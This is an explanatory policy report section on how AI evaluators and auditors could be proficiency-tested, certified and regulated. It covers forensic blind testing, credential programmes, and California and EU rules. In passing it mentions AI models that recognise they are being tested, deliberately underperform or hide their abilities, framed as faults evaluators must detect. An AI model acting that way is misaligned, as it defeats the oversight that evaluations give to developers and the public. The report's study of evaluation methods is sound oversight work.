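People behave differently when they know they are being tested. *Implementing blind proficiency testing in forensic laboratories* (Mejia, Cuellar and Salyards, 2020) reviews studies that compared declared tests with blind ones, which look like ordinary work. The direct comparisons come from drug-testing and blood-lead laboratories, not forensic ones. In two studies from the 1970s, covering 24 and 10 drug-testing laboratories, the laboratories missed more drugs on blind tests. False alarms were more common on blind tests in one study and less common in the other. A 2001 study of blood-lead testing at two large state laboratories found more errors on blind tests and suggested that staff had made a special effort with the declared samples. A veterinary paper describes one way a laboratory can do this, which is to measure a declared sample several times and report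 the average, though it would measure an ordinary sample only once.

An AI evaluator could do much the same by running a test 200 times instead of 20, or by asking the most senior colleague to check everything. A declared test therefore measures what evaluators can do with extra care, but clients need to know how they usually work. Blind tests can also catch deliberate misconduct, since someone who skips runs and invents the results is unlikely to do so during a declared test.

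The Houston Forensic Science Center runs one of the most thorough blind quality control programmes. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes the process. A quality division separate from the laboratory's testing sections invents a case, including a suspect's name, an address and an offence. It prepares evidence whose true source it knows, packages it like real police evidence and sends it in through the police property room. Between 2015 and 2018 the division submitted 973 such samples, and analysts recognised only 51 as tests.

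Analysts recognized some blind tests from small details. They noticed that the handwriting on one early batch of forms was "too neat", and an examiner identified a planted crowbar because its fingerprints didn't match the way anyone would hold one. Mejia and colleagues report that Houston spends about as much on blind tests as on declared ones, and few laboratories can afford to double their testing budget. In 2014, 98% of American forensic laboratories used some kind of proficiency test, but only 10% used blind ones, down from more than 20% in 2002.

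Houston's firearms results look much better than those of the 2023 CTS test. *Blind testing in firearms* (Neuman, Hundl et al., 2022) reports on 51 hidden cases with 570 determinations. The examiners never declared a match between items from different guns and never ruled out a true match. But 40% of the results were inconclusive, including 74% of those where the items came from different guns. The examiners' experience ranged from 5.5 to 23 years and made no significant difference to how often they reached a definite answer. With only 11 examiners, all following the same procedures, the study can't show that experience is irrelevant.

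The Houston results also don't show that blind tests produce fewer errors than declared ones, because the study had no declared group for comparison, the evidence was different, and two examiners had to agree on every conclusion. The second examiner could normally see the first one's answer, which Scurich and Albright consider worse than useless as a check. They cite the only study of the question in firearms work, which found that the odds of disagreement were five times higher when the second examiner didn't know the first one's conclusion. AI evaluators could easily avoid this problem by having the second reviewer grade a model's transcripts before seeing the first reviewer's grades.

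Disguising a whole test engagement as a real one would be much harder in AI than in forensic science. A police laboratory receives a steady flow of cases from strangers, but an evaluator who works with a handful of well-known developers would notice a fictitious one. A real developer could agree to plant a false record among its own, but the developer might tip off the evaluator, or claim that a real defect was a planted one. A neutral party would have to hold the list of planted records from the start and remove their effects from the report before it was published.

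A more practical option is to hide small test items in the evaluator's real work. An evaluation often produces thousands of transcripts for people to read, and the evaluator's own quality staff could slip in a few whose faults they already know. This would test how well people read transcripts under normal conditions, but not whether they had designed the evaluation sensibly.

### How much a short test can tell

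Suppose a test provider creates records for a fictional developer and plants 20 defects in them, such as an approval dated after the release or a safety test that used an older version of the model. A candidate auditor who finds 16 of them has a detection rate of 80%.

The candidate's true detection rate, meaning the share of such defects that the candidate would find over a very long series of tests, could be quite different. If each defect is equally hard to find and finding one doesn't help with the next, the number found follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in 20 tosses of a biased coin. The 95% interval then runs between two limits:

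- At a true rate of about 56%, the candidate would find 16 or more defects only 2.5% of the time.
- At a true rate of about 94%, the candidate would find 16 or fewer only 2.5% of the time.

The result is therefore consistent with missing anywhere from about one in 17 defects to almost half of them, so the test can't reliably rank candidates with similar scores. If a second candidate finds 13 defects, that is weak evidence that the first is better. Two equally good candidates who each find 72.5% of defects in the long run would differ by three or more defects over a third of the time.

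The same test does better at screening out weak candidates. If the pass mark is 16, the chance of passing depends on the true rate as follows:

| True detection rate | Chance of finding at least 16 of 20 |
|---|---|
| 60% | 5% |
| 70% | 24% |
| 80% | 63% |
| 90% | 96% |

A pass is reasonable evidence that a candidate's true detection rate is above 60%. But more than a third of candidates whose true rate is exactly 80% would fail, so a single failure shouldn't end a career. A longer test narrows the interval, which is about 71% to 87% for someone who finds 80 of 100 defects. Few candidates or employers would want a test five times as long, which is another reason to hide small tests in routine work, where the results add up over months. But old results gradually lose value as methods change and skills fade.

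The test must also include sound records so that the provider can count false alarms. Otherwise, a candidate could find all 20 defects by flagging every record as defective. The planted defects are only those the provider thought of, so an auditor who finds them all could still miss a kind of failure that nobody has seen before. Such failures may be common in a young field.

### When the method is wrong

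A more basic limitation of proficiency tests is that an evaluator's skill can't make up for an invalid method. Mejia and colleagues point out that a forensic examiner can apply an inferior method perfectly and still get the wrong answer. Firearms examination may be an example. If a gun doesn't mark its bullets the same way each time, even the most careful examiner can't reliably trace a bullet to it.

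If a hacking exercise measures only skill at puzzles, or a model recognises that it is being tested, a better evaluator will only get the misleading result more precisely. A proficiency test could make this worse by rewarding people who follow the accepted method and marking down someone who correctly departs from it. This risk is greatest when the test provider treats the majority's answer as the right one.

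Kalkar and colleagues reply that the field should validate its methods separately from its people. *Solving Daubert's Dilemma for the Forensic Sciences Through Blind Testing* similarly distinguishes "foundational validity", which concerns a discipline's method as a whole, from "validity as applied", which concerns a particular laboratory's work. An evaluator's test score is evidence only of validity as applied.

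Under the proposal, research bodies or measurement institutes would study what each method can detect, under which conditions and with what limitations, and publish their test materials so that others could repeat the work. IVOs would have to justify their choice of method for each question, and the body that grants them IVO status, which need not be part of government, would check the justification. They would also have to disclose when no reliable method exists. Similarly, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's guidance covers the validity of the computer models that predict how a reactor will behave in an accident, including checks of their predictions against experiments.

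An equivalent check in AI would compare an evaluation's predictions about a model with the model's later behaviour in use. This is feasible for common faults, such as inventing sources, but much harder for the rare disasters that most concern frontier evaluators. Validation is also slow, and a method that works on today's model may fail on a successor that is better at recognising tests.

Separate validation is still the right answer to the objection, but for now it leaves few methods with much evidence behind them. Kalkar and colleagues accept that the institutions to validate methods and test evaluators don't yet exist, and want the requirements to tighten as those institutions develop. Some proficiency tests needn't wait for them. For example, a test provider can write records in which a company tested the wrong version of its model, and check whether an auditor notices. The provider knows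 the right answer because it wrote the records. It is much harder to test fairly whether an evaluator can tell that a model is hiding its abilities. A provider can train one model to hide them in a known way, but nobody can yet be sure that other models would do it the same way.

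## Certificates for people and accreditation for organisations

An evaluation company can test its own recruits, but the people who rely on its reports usually can't. A government department that wants an AI system checked, for example, may have nobody on staff who could write or mark a proficiency test. Other professions deal with this problem by having a certifier test each practitioner and an accreditor check the certifier, so that a public body can rely on both instead of examining every practitioner itself.

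Such chains already exist in AI, but they lead to certificates in AI governance and in auditing how organisations manage AI. None of the credentials described below requires a candidate to evaluate a frontier model.

### How the chain works

TRECCERT, a company that certifies professionals, offers a certificate for lead auditors of ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for the systems that organisations use to manage AI. Candidates enrol online at a standard price of €699, and a proctor supervises them remotely. The ANSI National Accreditation Board (ANAB), an American accreditor, accredited the programme after examining how TRECCERT designs and awards the certificate. ANAB has signed an international agreement under which accreditors recognise one another's decisions, so employers in other countries should be able to rely on the certificate.

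ANAB accredited TRECCERT under ISO/IEC 17024, the international standard for bodies that certify people. By TRECCERT's account, the standard requires a certifier to:

- base its assessment on a study of what the job involves;
- run secure, valid and reliable exams;
- treat candidates impartially and openly;
- keep checking that certificate holders are competent, including through recertification.

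Accreditation also limits a conflict of interest. Many certifiers sell courses as well as exams, and could please their customers by teaching them the answers. The International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), a membership body that certifies people in privacy and AI governance, must keep its training and certification departments separate to stay accredited. According to IAPP's *Certification FAQs*, its instructors know which topics an exam covers but can't see the questions.

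A similar chain exists for organisations. A company that wants to show it manages AI properly can hire a firm to audit and certify it against ISO/IEC 42001. Inside Public Accounting's *Aprio Earns Accreditation for AI Governance Certification* (2026) reports that ANAB accredited Aprio, an accounting firm in Atlanta, to do this work from 24 April 2026. ISO/IEC 42006:2025 sets the requirements for firms that audit and certify AI management systems, adding AI-specific rules to the general standard for firms that certify management systems of any kind. Kalkar and colleagues suggest drawing on ISO/IEC 42006 when designing the rules for recognising independent verification organisations (IVOs).

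The checks at each stage are mostly of procedures. ANAB looks at how TRECCERT sets and runs its exams, not at what certified auditors miss when they work for clients. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate likewise covers how a company manages AI. In the earlier example of the network test, an auditor could confirm that the developer had a sound procedure for testing models before release without learning whether the model could break into a company's network. A public body would therefore be wrong to treat the certificate as evidence about the model, even if everyone in the chain had done their job.

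### What the existing credentials test

The AI Governance Professional certificate (AIGP) from IAPP is the easiest of the main credentials to enter. *The Artificial Intelligence Governance Professional Certification Explained*, from the exam-preparation company Training Camp, lists no prerequisites. Candidates have two and three-quarter hours to answer 100 multiple-choice questions, some of which describe a scenario. IAPP advises at least 30 hours of study. It promises that the exam will cover only the topics on its published list, which is fair to candidates but means that it can't test how they would handle an unfamiliar problem.

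IAPP sets the pass mark for its multiple-choice exam by trying out the questions, analysing the results statistically and having a board of experts decide how many correct answers a competent person should give. Successful candidates must join IAPP or pay a maintenance fee before their certification is valid, and they keep it through continuing education and further payments.

The AIGP, IAPP's AI certificate, apparently lacks the ANAB accreditation that IAPP's older privacy certificates have. IAPP's *ANAB Accreditation* names only four accredited credentials, all of them in privacy. The FAQs do say that ANAB recognises IAPP's certifications, but only in general terms.

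ISACA, an association for information-systems auditors, offers the Advanced in AI Audit certificate (AAIA) to people who already audit. Holders of its Certified Information Systems Auditor credential are eligible. So are certified internal auditors and several kinds of qualified accountant, provided their role focuses on auditing or advising on information technology, according to ISACA's *How to get AAIA certified*. The exam has 90 multiple-choice questions and lasts two and a half hours, according to the training company Digicomp's *Advanced in AI Audit™ (AAIA™)*. Holders must complete ten hours of AI education each year. They renew every three years without sitting another exam, according to O*NET OnLine's *Certification*.

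ISACA's *What is covered on the AAIA exam?* gives 46% of the exam to AI operations, 33% to governance and risk, and 21% to auditing tools and techniques. The operations part includes techniques for testing AI and threats specific to it, so a holder should know that adversarial testing exists and roughly what it is for. ISACA also lists 23 tasks that the exam covers. Twenty-one begin with "evaluate", but most are about an organisation's policies, controls, data or suppliers. One does involve evaluating models, to check that they are "aligned to business objectives, policies, and procedures", which is quite different from what an alignment researcher at Apollo would mean by "aligned".

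The International Association of Algorithmic Auditors (IAAA) has been working towards a credential for longer than ISACA has offered one, but it doesn't appear to have launched an exam of its own. When it formed in December 2023, its plans included a code of conduct, training curricula and "eventually, a certification program", according to Semafor's *New group aims to professionalize AI auditing* (2023). One of its working groups has since produced a body of knowledge, which lists topics an exam could cover. The group's leader works for the audit firm A-LIGN, and A-LIGN's *The Seville Declaration on the Professionalisation of AI Auditing* (2025) reproduces a statement from a workshop where the group met. The workshop's participants reported limited agreement on the qualifications an auditor needs, and no consensus on methods, metrics or procedures.

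The "AI and Algorithm Auditor Certificate Program" seems to belong to BABL AI, an auditing firm, although *AI Audit Objects, Credentialing, and the Race-to-the-Bottom* (Faveri, Auld and Renckens, 2024) attributes it to the IAAA, which BABL AI's chief executive, Shea Brown, helped to found. BABL AI's *AI & Algorithm Auditor Certificate Program Handbook* (2024) describes three levels of award. A student who watches the lectures for one course and scores at least 70% on the quizzes gets a certificate of completion, and a student who finishes all five courses gets a professional certificate. To become a certified auditor, the student must also sign a code of ethics, score at least 70% on a practical project and pass an exam.

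BABL AI's exam comes closer to real audit work than the other two. It has about 40 questions, some requiring short written answers, on case studies such as an algorithm that ranks job applicants by comparing their CVs with job descriptions. The project combines exercises in risk assessment, bias testing and auditing. But the technical standard is modest. The courses teach students to "recognize elements of basic Python code" and cover enough statistical testing for a non-technical auditor to talk to a specialist. BABL AI warns in its handbook that the training doesn't prepare anyone to audit without a more experienced auditor's supervision.

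| | AI Governance Professional (IAPP) | Advanced in AI Audit (ISACA) | Certified AI & Algorithm Auditor (BABL AI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry | No prerequisites | An existing audit or accounting credential | Five courses, a practical project and a signed code of ethics |
| Examination | 100 multiple-choice questions | 90 multiple-choice questions | About 40 multiple-choice and short-answer questions on case studies |
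| Renewal | Continuing education, plus a fee or membership | Ten hours of AI education a year | A short exam, continuing education or both, every year |
| Never tested | Any practical work | Any practical work | Designing or running an evaluation of a frontier model |

Other certificates relate less closely to the work of a frontier evaluator. The engineering association IEEE, for example, certifies people in its own AI ethics framework and invites applications from anyone with a year's professional experience of using AI.

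Many of these credentials would still be useful on an audit team. Someone with ISACA's certificate probably knows how to plan an audit, choose a sample of records and judge whether a document supports a company's claim, which many machine-learning researchers have never had to do. But none of the three exams would show whether a candidate could bypass a model's safeguards, notice that a model was deliberately underperforming, or judge what can be concluded from 12 successes in 40 attempts.

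### Two proposals for a new credential

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed a Frontier AI Auditor Accreditation Program that would certify people as well as accredit organisations. Everyone would start with a basic certificate in AI systems, audit methods and ethics. Specialists could then add endorsements in capability evaluation, alignment, control (keeping a model safe even if it is trying to cause harm), information security, cybersecurity or biosecurity. An organisation would earn accreditation by employing people with these credentials and having a system for managing the quality of its work.

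The endorsements would help in the earlier case, where a developer asks a hacking specialist about biological weapons. The specialist might hold the basic certificate and the cybersecurity endorsement, but the client could see that the biosecurity endorsement was missing. People with no credential could still work on audits in limited roles, such as technical analysis. This would let newcomers learn on the job and keep the field open to researchers who excel at one kind of test but don't want to become auditors.

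Kalkar and colleagues propose a "Certified Evaluation Professional" credential, divided by sector or region, so that an evaluator might qualify for work in schools or hospitals. An accredited body would issue the credential and require periodic recertification, and an IVO could keep its official status only if its staff were certified. A public body could then approve an organisation based partly on its employees' certificates, without testing each employee.

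Kalkar and colleagues suggest basing this credential on IAPP's AIGP. This is an odd choice, because they also want evaluators to prove their skills in proficiency tests, and the AIGP's multiple-choice exam is a poor substitute for those. The AIGP could reasonably serve as a model for administration, since it has a published syllabus, separates teaching from testing and requires renewal, but the exam itself would have to be very different.

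Both proposals accept that a certificate proves little about how someone will work years later, and both would have an outside body inspect finished audits. Brundage and colleagues want an "auditor of auditors", a non-profit modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of American listed companies. The government would give final approval to its standards, and the non-profit could fine auditors or withdraw their accreditation. It could also pay more than a government agency, which would help it hire people who can earn high salaries at the firms it inspects. It might check an audit by having a second auditor repeat the work with the same access. This would be expensive, but it is the most direct way to find out whether the conclusion depends on the evidence or on the auditor.

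In Kalkar and colleagues' proposal, the oversight body would inspect a random selection of engagements, along with evaluations that had serious consequences and cases that drew credible complaints. It would accept each piece of work, accept it with corrections or declare it materially deficient. If the evidence didn't support a conclusion, the IVO would have to redo the analysis at its own expense. After serious or repeated failures, the IVO couldn't take new work while the body reviewed its status.

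Neither scheme exists yet. Kalkar and colleagues concluded in 2026 that "neither the criteria nor the institutions to accredit or certify AI evaluators exist". TRECCERT and Aprio are accredited, but their accreditations concern the auditing of management systems, not AI evaluation. They do show that some of the institutions needn't be new. ANAB already accredits bodies that certify people and providers of proficiency tests, so the larger gap is in the criteria. An accreditor can check that an exam matches the job, but someone first has to define the job and write the exam.

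The small size of the field makes exams difficult to calibrate. IAPP has enough candidates to calibrate its exams, and more than 41,000 people hold one of its certifications. Frontier auditing may need only a few dozen to a few hundred people. If 200 people divided evenly among the six endorsements that Brundage and colleagues suggest, about 33 would sit each exam. With so few results, a certifier would struggle to tell whether a question identified good evaluators or was just confusing. Practical exercises marked by several experts would suit a small group better, though the experts would often be marking people they knew.

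### Whether to certify now or wait

Faveri and colleagues argue for setting a minimum standard early. They worry that certifiers will compete for customers in the easiest ways, by charging less and issuing certificates faster. If every certifier does this, training and exams get worse. Policymakers could prevent this by setting minimum requirements for training and credentials that no certifier could undercut.

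The market has grown since Faveri and colleagues made this argument in May 2024, but there is little evidence so far that standards are falling. TRECCERT's introductory price of €519 for its new certificates is an ordinary discount. ISACA announced in *Six additional global credentials now included among prerequisites* that more kinds of auditor could apply for its AI certificate. The added credentials were mainly foreign equivalents of ones it already accepted, so they don't suggest that entry has become easier. Pass rates and the later performance of people who passed would be much better evidence.

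There is also a practical case for starting now, because developers are already choosing evaluators, and without a common standard they can choose on reputation, price or friendliness. A basic credential would at least let a client reject someone who had never studied statistics or audit evidence. Much of what it would cover is well established and won't change with the next model, such as the mathematics of 12 successes in 40 attempts and the need to check that a company released the same version that it tested. The participants in Seville thought the lack of an established profession was a danger, because without one, general commitments to AI safety would fail to identify and reduce many of the risks.

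The case for delaying certification is strongest for the newer parts of the work. ISO/IEC 17024 requires an exam to be based on a study of the job, and a frontier evaluator's job changes every few months. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) describes AI auditing as lacking the standard tools, metrics and processes that auditors have in finance and healthcare. An exam written now would have to test whichever methods were popular, and would give people a reason to keep using them after better ones appeared. Brundage and colleagues similarly warn that standards in general should not "lock in immature practices", and note that traditional standards take years to update, while AI capabilities can change within months.

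Even Faveri and colleagues concede that training more auditors depends on first creating standards and assessment methods. They also suggest that governments could begin by requiring companies to complete assessments without specifying what these must contain. That would be quick and flexible, but it would not stop the race to the bottom that worries them, because a company could meet the requirement with the cheapest assessment on the market.

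Certifying too early could do two kinds of harm. Suppose 100 people apply for a certificate in frontier evaluation, 30 of them can do the work, and 80% of those 30 pass the exam. How much a client can infer from the certificate then depends on how many of the other 70 also pass.

| Share of the other 70 who pass | Certificate holders | Holders who can do the work |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80 | 30% |
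| 40% | 52 | 46% |
| 10% | 31 | 77% |

In the first case, the exam measures something unrelated to the work. A client who picks a certificate holder at random has a 30% chance of getting a capable evaluator, the same as without the certificate, but will probably feel much safer. In the last case, the certificate is very useful. Nobody can tell these cases apart by reading the syllabus. To tell them apart, a certifier has to compare exam results with performance on work whose right answers are known, but many frontier evaluations have no agreed right answer.

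In all three cases, the exam also fails six of the 30 capable people. If the law allows only certificate holders to do the work, the field loses a fifth of its capable evaluators. Entry conditions can exclude people even before the exam. A researcher who had spent years testing frontier models at METR couldn't obtain ISACA's AI certificate without first qualifying in auditing or accounting, while an accountant in an IT audit role who had never tested a model could apply immediately. ISACA designed the certificate for experienced auditors, so its conditions are reasonable for that purpose. But it would be damaging if a government or large client, looking for an existing credential to put in a contract, chose this one for frontier evaluations.

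The British government's 2025 roadmap for third-party AI assurance planned a consortium that would first develop a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework, as the foundations for certifying or registering professionals later. Kalkar and colleagues also favour stages. They would first ask an IVO to show its technical expertise, its knowledge of the field where the AI system is used, and its quality-control procedures. A small IVO could meet the last requirement with detailed protocols and conflict-of-interest declarations, without setting up a compliance department.

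A staged approach answers most of the objections, as long as early certificates are narrow and optional. A certifier could now test people on audit evidence, basic statistics, independence and the secure handling of confidential material. It could add an endorsement in cybersecurity fairly soon, because a test provider can build a network with known weaknesses and see which ones a candidate finds. An endorsement in detecting models that hide their abilities should wait until researchers can show that a detection method works. Until then, a certificate that called its holder an "AI safety auditor" would overstate what the certifier had tested. Clients could rely on a more modest certificate confirming that the holder can trace a company's safety claims to its records.

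## What the law requires of AI auditors

In September 2026 California became the first American state to regulate who may conduct AI audits, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. One new law, AB 1405, creates a public registry that auditors must join before doing certain kinds of work. The other, SB 813, lets the state recognise organisations with demonstrated expertise as independent verification organisations (IVOs), and applying is voluntary. Neither law requires an auditor to hold a certificate. The state's Government Operations Agency will run both schemes.

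Both laws regulate auditors, but neither stops a developer from releasing a model without an audit, so the CBS News headline *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* is misleading. Some other state laws do require audits of particular products. For example, SB 1119 requires companies that run companion chatbots to have independent child-safety audits, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*.

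### Who must register in California

AB 1405 applies only to a "covered AI audit". The enacted text, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), defines this as an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems necessary for an AI system or model to comply with state law.

In the earlier example of the network test, the evaluator probably wouldn't have to register, because measuring what a model can do isn't checking a control that the law requires. The auditor probably would, because SB 53, a 2025 California law, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. Some work is harder to classify. An evaluator who attacks a safeguard that a developer promised in its framework is arguably auditing a control.

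To register, an auditor gives the agency:

- its business name and contact details;
- a list of the California laws under which it conducts audits;
- any relevant certifications or accreditations it holds;
- a description of its services, in no more than 500 words;
- a standard operating procedure, which names the standards it applies and gives the basis for any claim that its methods are accurate, reliable or valid.

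The agency publishes this information, except for trade secrets the auditor has redacted, with a notice that registration isn't an endorsement. An auditor with a poor method can therefore register, but it has to justify the method publicly. The agency can charge an annual fee, but no more than the scheme reasonably costs to run.

AB 1405 includes no test of skill and lists no grounds for refusing a complete application, so an unskilled applicant could register. From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a covered audit without registering, which will make registration a licence in the legal sense. The law lets the agency adopt further professional standards later, including standards of competence.

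The existing competence rule applies after registration and requires the people assigned to each audit to have, between them, the knowledge and skills it needs. Under this rule, a team of hacking specialists could not audit a developer's biological safeguards without a biologist. Auditors must also follow widely recognised industry standards, but only "to the extent appropriate standards are available", and there are none for much frontier work.

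Registered auditors also have to be independent. They can't audit a company if they have an interest or relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity, although reasonable payment for the audit doesn't count. They can't audit their own work, such as a monitoring system they built for the same client, and individuals can't negotiate for a job with the company during the audit. The audit report must describe any material gaps in the auditor's evidence or access, such as a gap left when a developer withholds internal messages.

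The agency can investigate after somebody reports that an auditor has broken these rules, but AB 1405 doesn't provide for the routine inspections of finished audits that Brundage et al. and Kalkar et al. recommend. Auditors must give their report to the company they audited but don't have to publish it. A company that has received a false pass has little reason to complain, so the people most likely to report a violation may be the auditor's employees, whom the law protects from retaliation.

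An auditor that violates AB 1405 can lose its registration, and the agency can refer the case to the state's Attorney General. Before removing an auditor, the agency must give it written notice and a reasonable opportunity to fix the problem or contest the decision. The law sets no fine for auditing without registration, and an auditor that never registered can't be removed. To act against unregistered auditors, the state would probably have to rely on its general powers against unlawful business practices.

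### Separate treatment for accountants

Accountants and accounting firms with a California licence or permit must register like other auditors. But AB 1405 treats them as meeting its independence and competence rules if they follow their own profession's standards, including the code of conduct of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. They can also follow those standards instead of AB 1405's detailed rules for audit reports, as long as the report covers the subjects the law requires.

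The enacted text exempts accountants from rules about the report they give their client, but they must still send the agency the same registration information as other auditors. The bill's official summary confusingly describes the exemption as covering the information that auditors report to the agency.

Exempt accountants must still be competent to do the work, because their professional standards require it, but for them the California Board of Accountancy enforces that duty. If the agency determines that an accountant in good standing has violated the law, it notifies the Board, which investigates and reports back. The Board regulates accountants, so it should be able to tell whether one had an undisclosed interest in a client, but it would probably need outside help to judge whether one had misread the results of a hacking test.

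### When the rules take effect

On 18 September, nine days after signing the laws, Governor Gavin Newsom told the agency to implement them sooner. Mondaq gives two deadlines for the agency to open the registry, 1 May and 1 December 2027. The text of the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) supports the December date, and the May deadline is for the criteria that IVOs must meet.

| Step | Date in the law | Date after the order |
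|---|---|---|
| Agency publishes IVO requirements and criteria | 1 January 2028 | 1 May 2027 |
| Agency opens the registry and begins registering auditors | 1 January 2029 | 1 December 2027 |
| Ban on covered audits by unregistered auditors begins | 1 January 2029 | No change |

If the agency meets its deadline, auditors will have 13 months in which they can register but don't have to. Those who register early will take on duties that their unregistered competitors can avoid, such as keeping the documents behind each audit for at least ten years. Auditors may register early anyway if clients prefer a registered auditor.

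The California Chamber of Commerce objected that a registry without standards is premature. The objection has some merit, because the registry will tell clients what each auditor claims to do but not how good its work is, and some clients will take a listing on a government website as a recommendation, despite the notice beside it. But the registry will also show how many organisations offer this work and which methods they use, information that regulators need to write sensible standards.

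Newsom's order partly addresses the Chamber's concern by scheduling the IVO criteria seven months before the registry. Those criteria won't bind ordinary registered auditors, but the agency could use what it learns from writing them to set standards for those auditors too.

### What an IVO must show

Summaries of SB 813 can be unreliable because the bill changed so much. In one early version, the Attorney General would have designated private regulatory organisations for renewable three-year terms. A later version gave much of the work to a new state commission. In its analysis of an earlier draft, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described independent verification organisations (IVOs) as "effectively super-auditors", able to assess whether a system exceeds the minimum legal requirements. The committee named the policy non-profit Fathom as the bill's sponsor and reported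 that technology trade associations opposed the bill.

The enacted text, in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), dropped both the three-year term and the commission. An applicant must now submit its qualifications, the benchmarks and methods it proposes to use, and documents that allow the agency to verify its application. When the agency writes the criteria for IVO status, it must consider at least whether an organisation:

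- assesses the risks of an AI system or model and identifies the metrics and methods behind its assessment;
- employs "or otherwise" engages people with enough technical expertise;
- identifies and manages its conflicts of interest;
- stays independent of the company it assesses.

None of these criteria requires a degree, a certificate or a minimum number of years in the field. The second also allows a small organisation to bring in specialists as contractors. But the law doesn't specify how an applicant should prove its expertise, so the agency could ask for a proficiency test, examples of past work or credentials.

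Much therefore depends on who advises the agency. It must convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The engineers know the systems better than almost anyone, but they will also help decide who is fit to assess their employers.

SB 813 also requires the agency to align its criteria with existing audit standards where practicable, and to accept earlier audits that satisfy its requirements. Mondaq expects this to save money for organisations that have already paid for audits under frameworks such as the management standard ISO/IEC 42001. But the agency might borrow too much from management standards because they are ready to use. An applicant could then do well by having tidy procedures, even if it had never tested a frontier model.

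A strict reading of the independence criterion could disqualify embedded evaluators, who have the best access. An IVO can accept payment at market rates if the amount doesn't depend on its findings, but it must have "no operational or management dependence" on the company it assesses. Transluce, for example, will rely on OpenAI's computing power and workspace. A more sensible reading would let an IVO use a developer's equipment for one assessment, but not depend on the developer's goodwill to stay in business.

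It is also unclear whether a specialist who only tests models can become an IVO. SB 813 defines an IVO as a kind of AI auditor, and an AI auditor as someone who conducts covered audits. But under a later provision, an IVO doesn't have to audit compliance with state law in order to register. That provision was probably meant to let in organisations that test for dangerous capabilities, and the agency could settle this when it publishes its criteria.

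The agency must also write procedures for suspending an IVO or ending its designation, taking into account failures to follow appropriate standards, false statements, conflicts of interest, poor documentation, cybersecurity lapses, and conduct that casts doubt on the organisation's integrity, objectivity or competence. SB 813 sets no expiry date for IVO status. Each IVO must send the agency and the Legislature an annual report on its methods, funding and governance, but the report need not cover its accuracy. Unless the agency adds periodic tests, an IVO whose best researchers have left could keep its status until a failure exposed the problem.

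### California's proposal to license and assign auditors

Newsom's order also told the agency to recommend changes to the state's AI safety laws, including whether to require large frontier developers to embed IVOs in their labs. The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, published on 18 November, recommends that the state set baseline safety standards and require independent testing and verification throughout a model's training, development and deployment. Its four outside advisers were Alondra Nelson, Rob Reich, Gillian Hadfield and Jason Goldman (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

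The agency also wants the state to license IVOs, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The state could revoke the licence of an IVO that failed to maintain enough independence or technical expertise. An auditor without IVO status loses some prestige and perhaps some clients under SB 813, but it would lose the work altogether if the state required audits and accepted them only from licensed IVOs.

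A second, more tentative recommendation is that the state consider having officials assign evaluations to auditors, instead of letting AI companies hire their own. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the labs so that the labs will keep working with them.

Assigning auditors to developers would stop developers from rewarding lenient auditors with more work, as would the common fund that Koivula and Tlaie proposed. But officials would need to know which auditors were good at which kinds of test. Developers have some of that knowledge, though they may misuse it, and well-meaning officials who lack it might pick the wrong specialists. The case for assignment is therefore much stronger if the state has evidence from proficiency tests in each speciality.

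The agency also proposes a surcharge on the fees that AI companies pay to auditors, to help fund CalCompute, a public cloud computing service. The surcharge would make paid audits more expensive just as the state was trying to encourage them, and it would raise nothing from METR's unpaid work. If developers could still choose their auditors, it would give them a small reason to prefer unpaid ones.

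If California made audits and auditor licences compulsory at the same time, there might be too few licensed auditors. Few evaluators specialise in frontier models, and some of them may not want to become regulated auditors. If only two or three organisations had licences when audits became compulsory, developers would have to queue for them, and the state would come under pressure to delay the requirement or grant licences more freely. California could avoid this by making audits compulsory only after it had licensed enough IVOs in each speciality.

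None of these recommendations is law. Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly. In his statement to CalMatters, he prioritised incident reporting and the power to shut down dangerous systems, so licences for auditors may come later.

Illinois has put more emphasis on demand for auditors. Its SB 315 calls for annual audits by competent auditors from 2028, a year before California bans unregistered auditors. Annual audits would give auditors steady work, which California's registry doesn't, but how strict the "competent" requirement is depends on who interprets it. The proposed federal FRONTIER AI Act hasn't become law.

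### The European Union's three routes

The EU has different rules for checking AI products and for evaluating general-purpose models. Its AI Act requires outside assessment of some high-risk products, including certain biometric systems. The assessor must be a notified body, an organisation that a national authority has designated to check products against EU law. The rules for these bodies have applied since August 2025.

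A notified body needs staff with knowledge and experience of the relevant types of AI system, as well as quality management, adequate cybersecurity and liability insurance. It must be independent of the company that makes the product and of that company's competitors. It can subcontract some of its work, but it must have enough in-house expertise to judge the subcontractor's work. California's criteria for IVOs have no such rule about subcontractors.

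The national authority can accept other documentary evidence of an applicant's competence in place of an accreditation certificate, but the European Commission and other member states then have two months to object instead of two weeks. If a notified body later fails to meet the requirements, the national authority can restrict, suspend or withdraw its designation.

The Commission can evaluate frontier models itself or appoint independent experts to do so, including members of its scientific advisory panel. Notified bodies don't assess these models as such. The Commission selects individuals, not firms, for the panel. They need current scientific or technical expertise in AI, independence from every AI provider, and the ability to work carefully and objectively. The independence requirement excludes many of the people with the most practical experience, because someone who earns a living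 from contracts with developers would struggle to meet it.

The third route is the one most relevant to outside evaluators. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, offers developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Developers who sign its safety chapter agree to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate their riskiest models in addition to their own staff. An evaluator qualifies by having:

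- significant expertise in the risk in question, and skill and experience in evaluating models;
- suitable information security;
- an agreement to protect any confidential commercial information that it needs to see.

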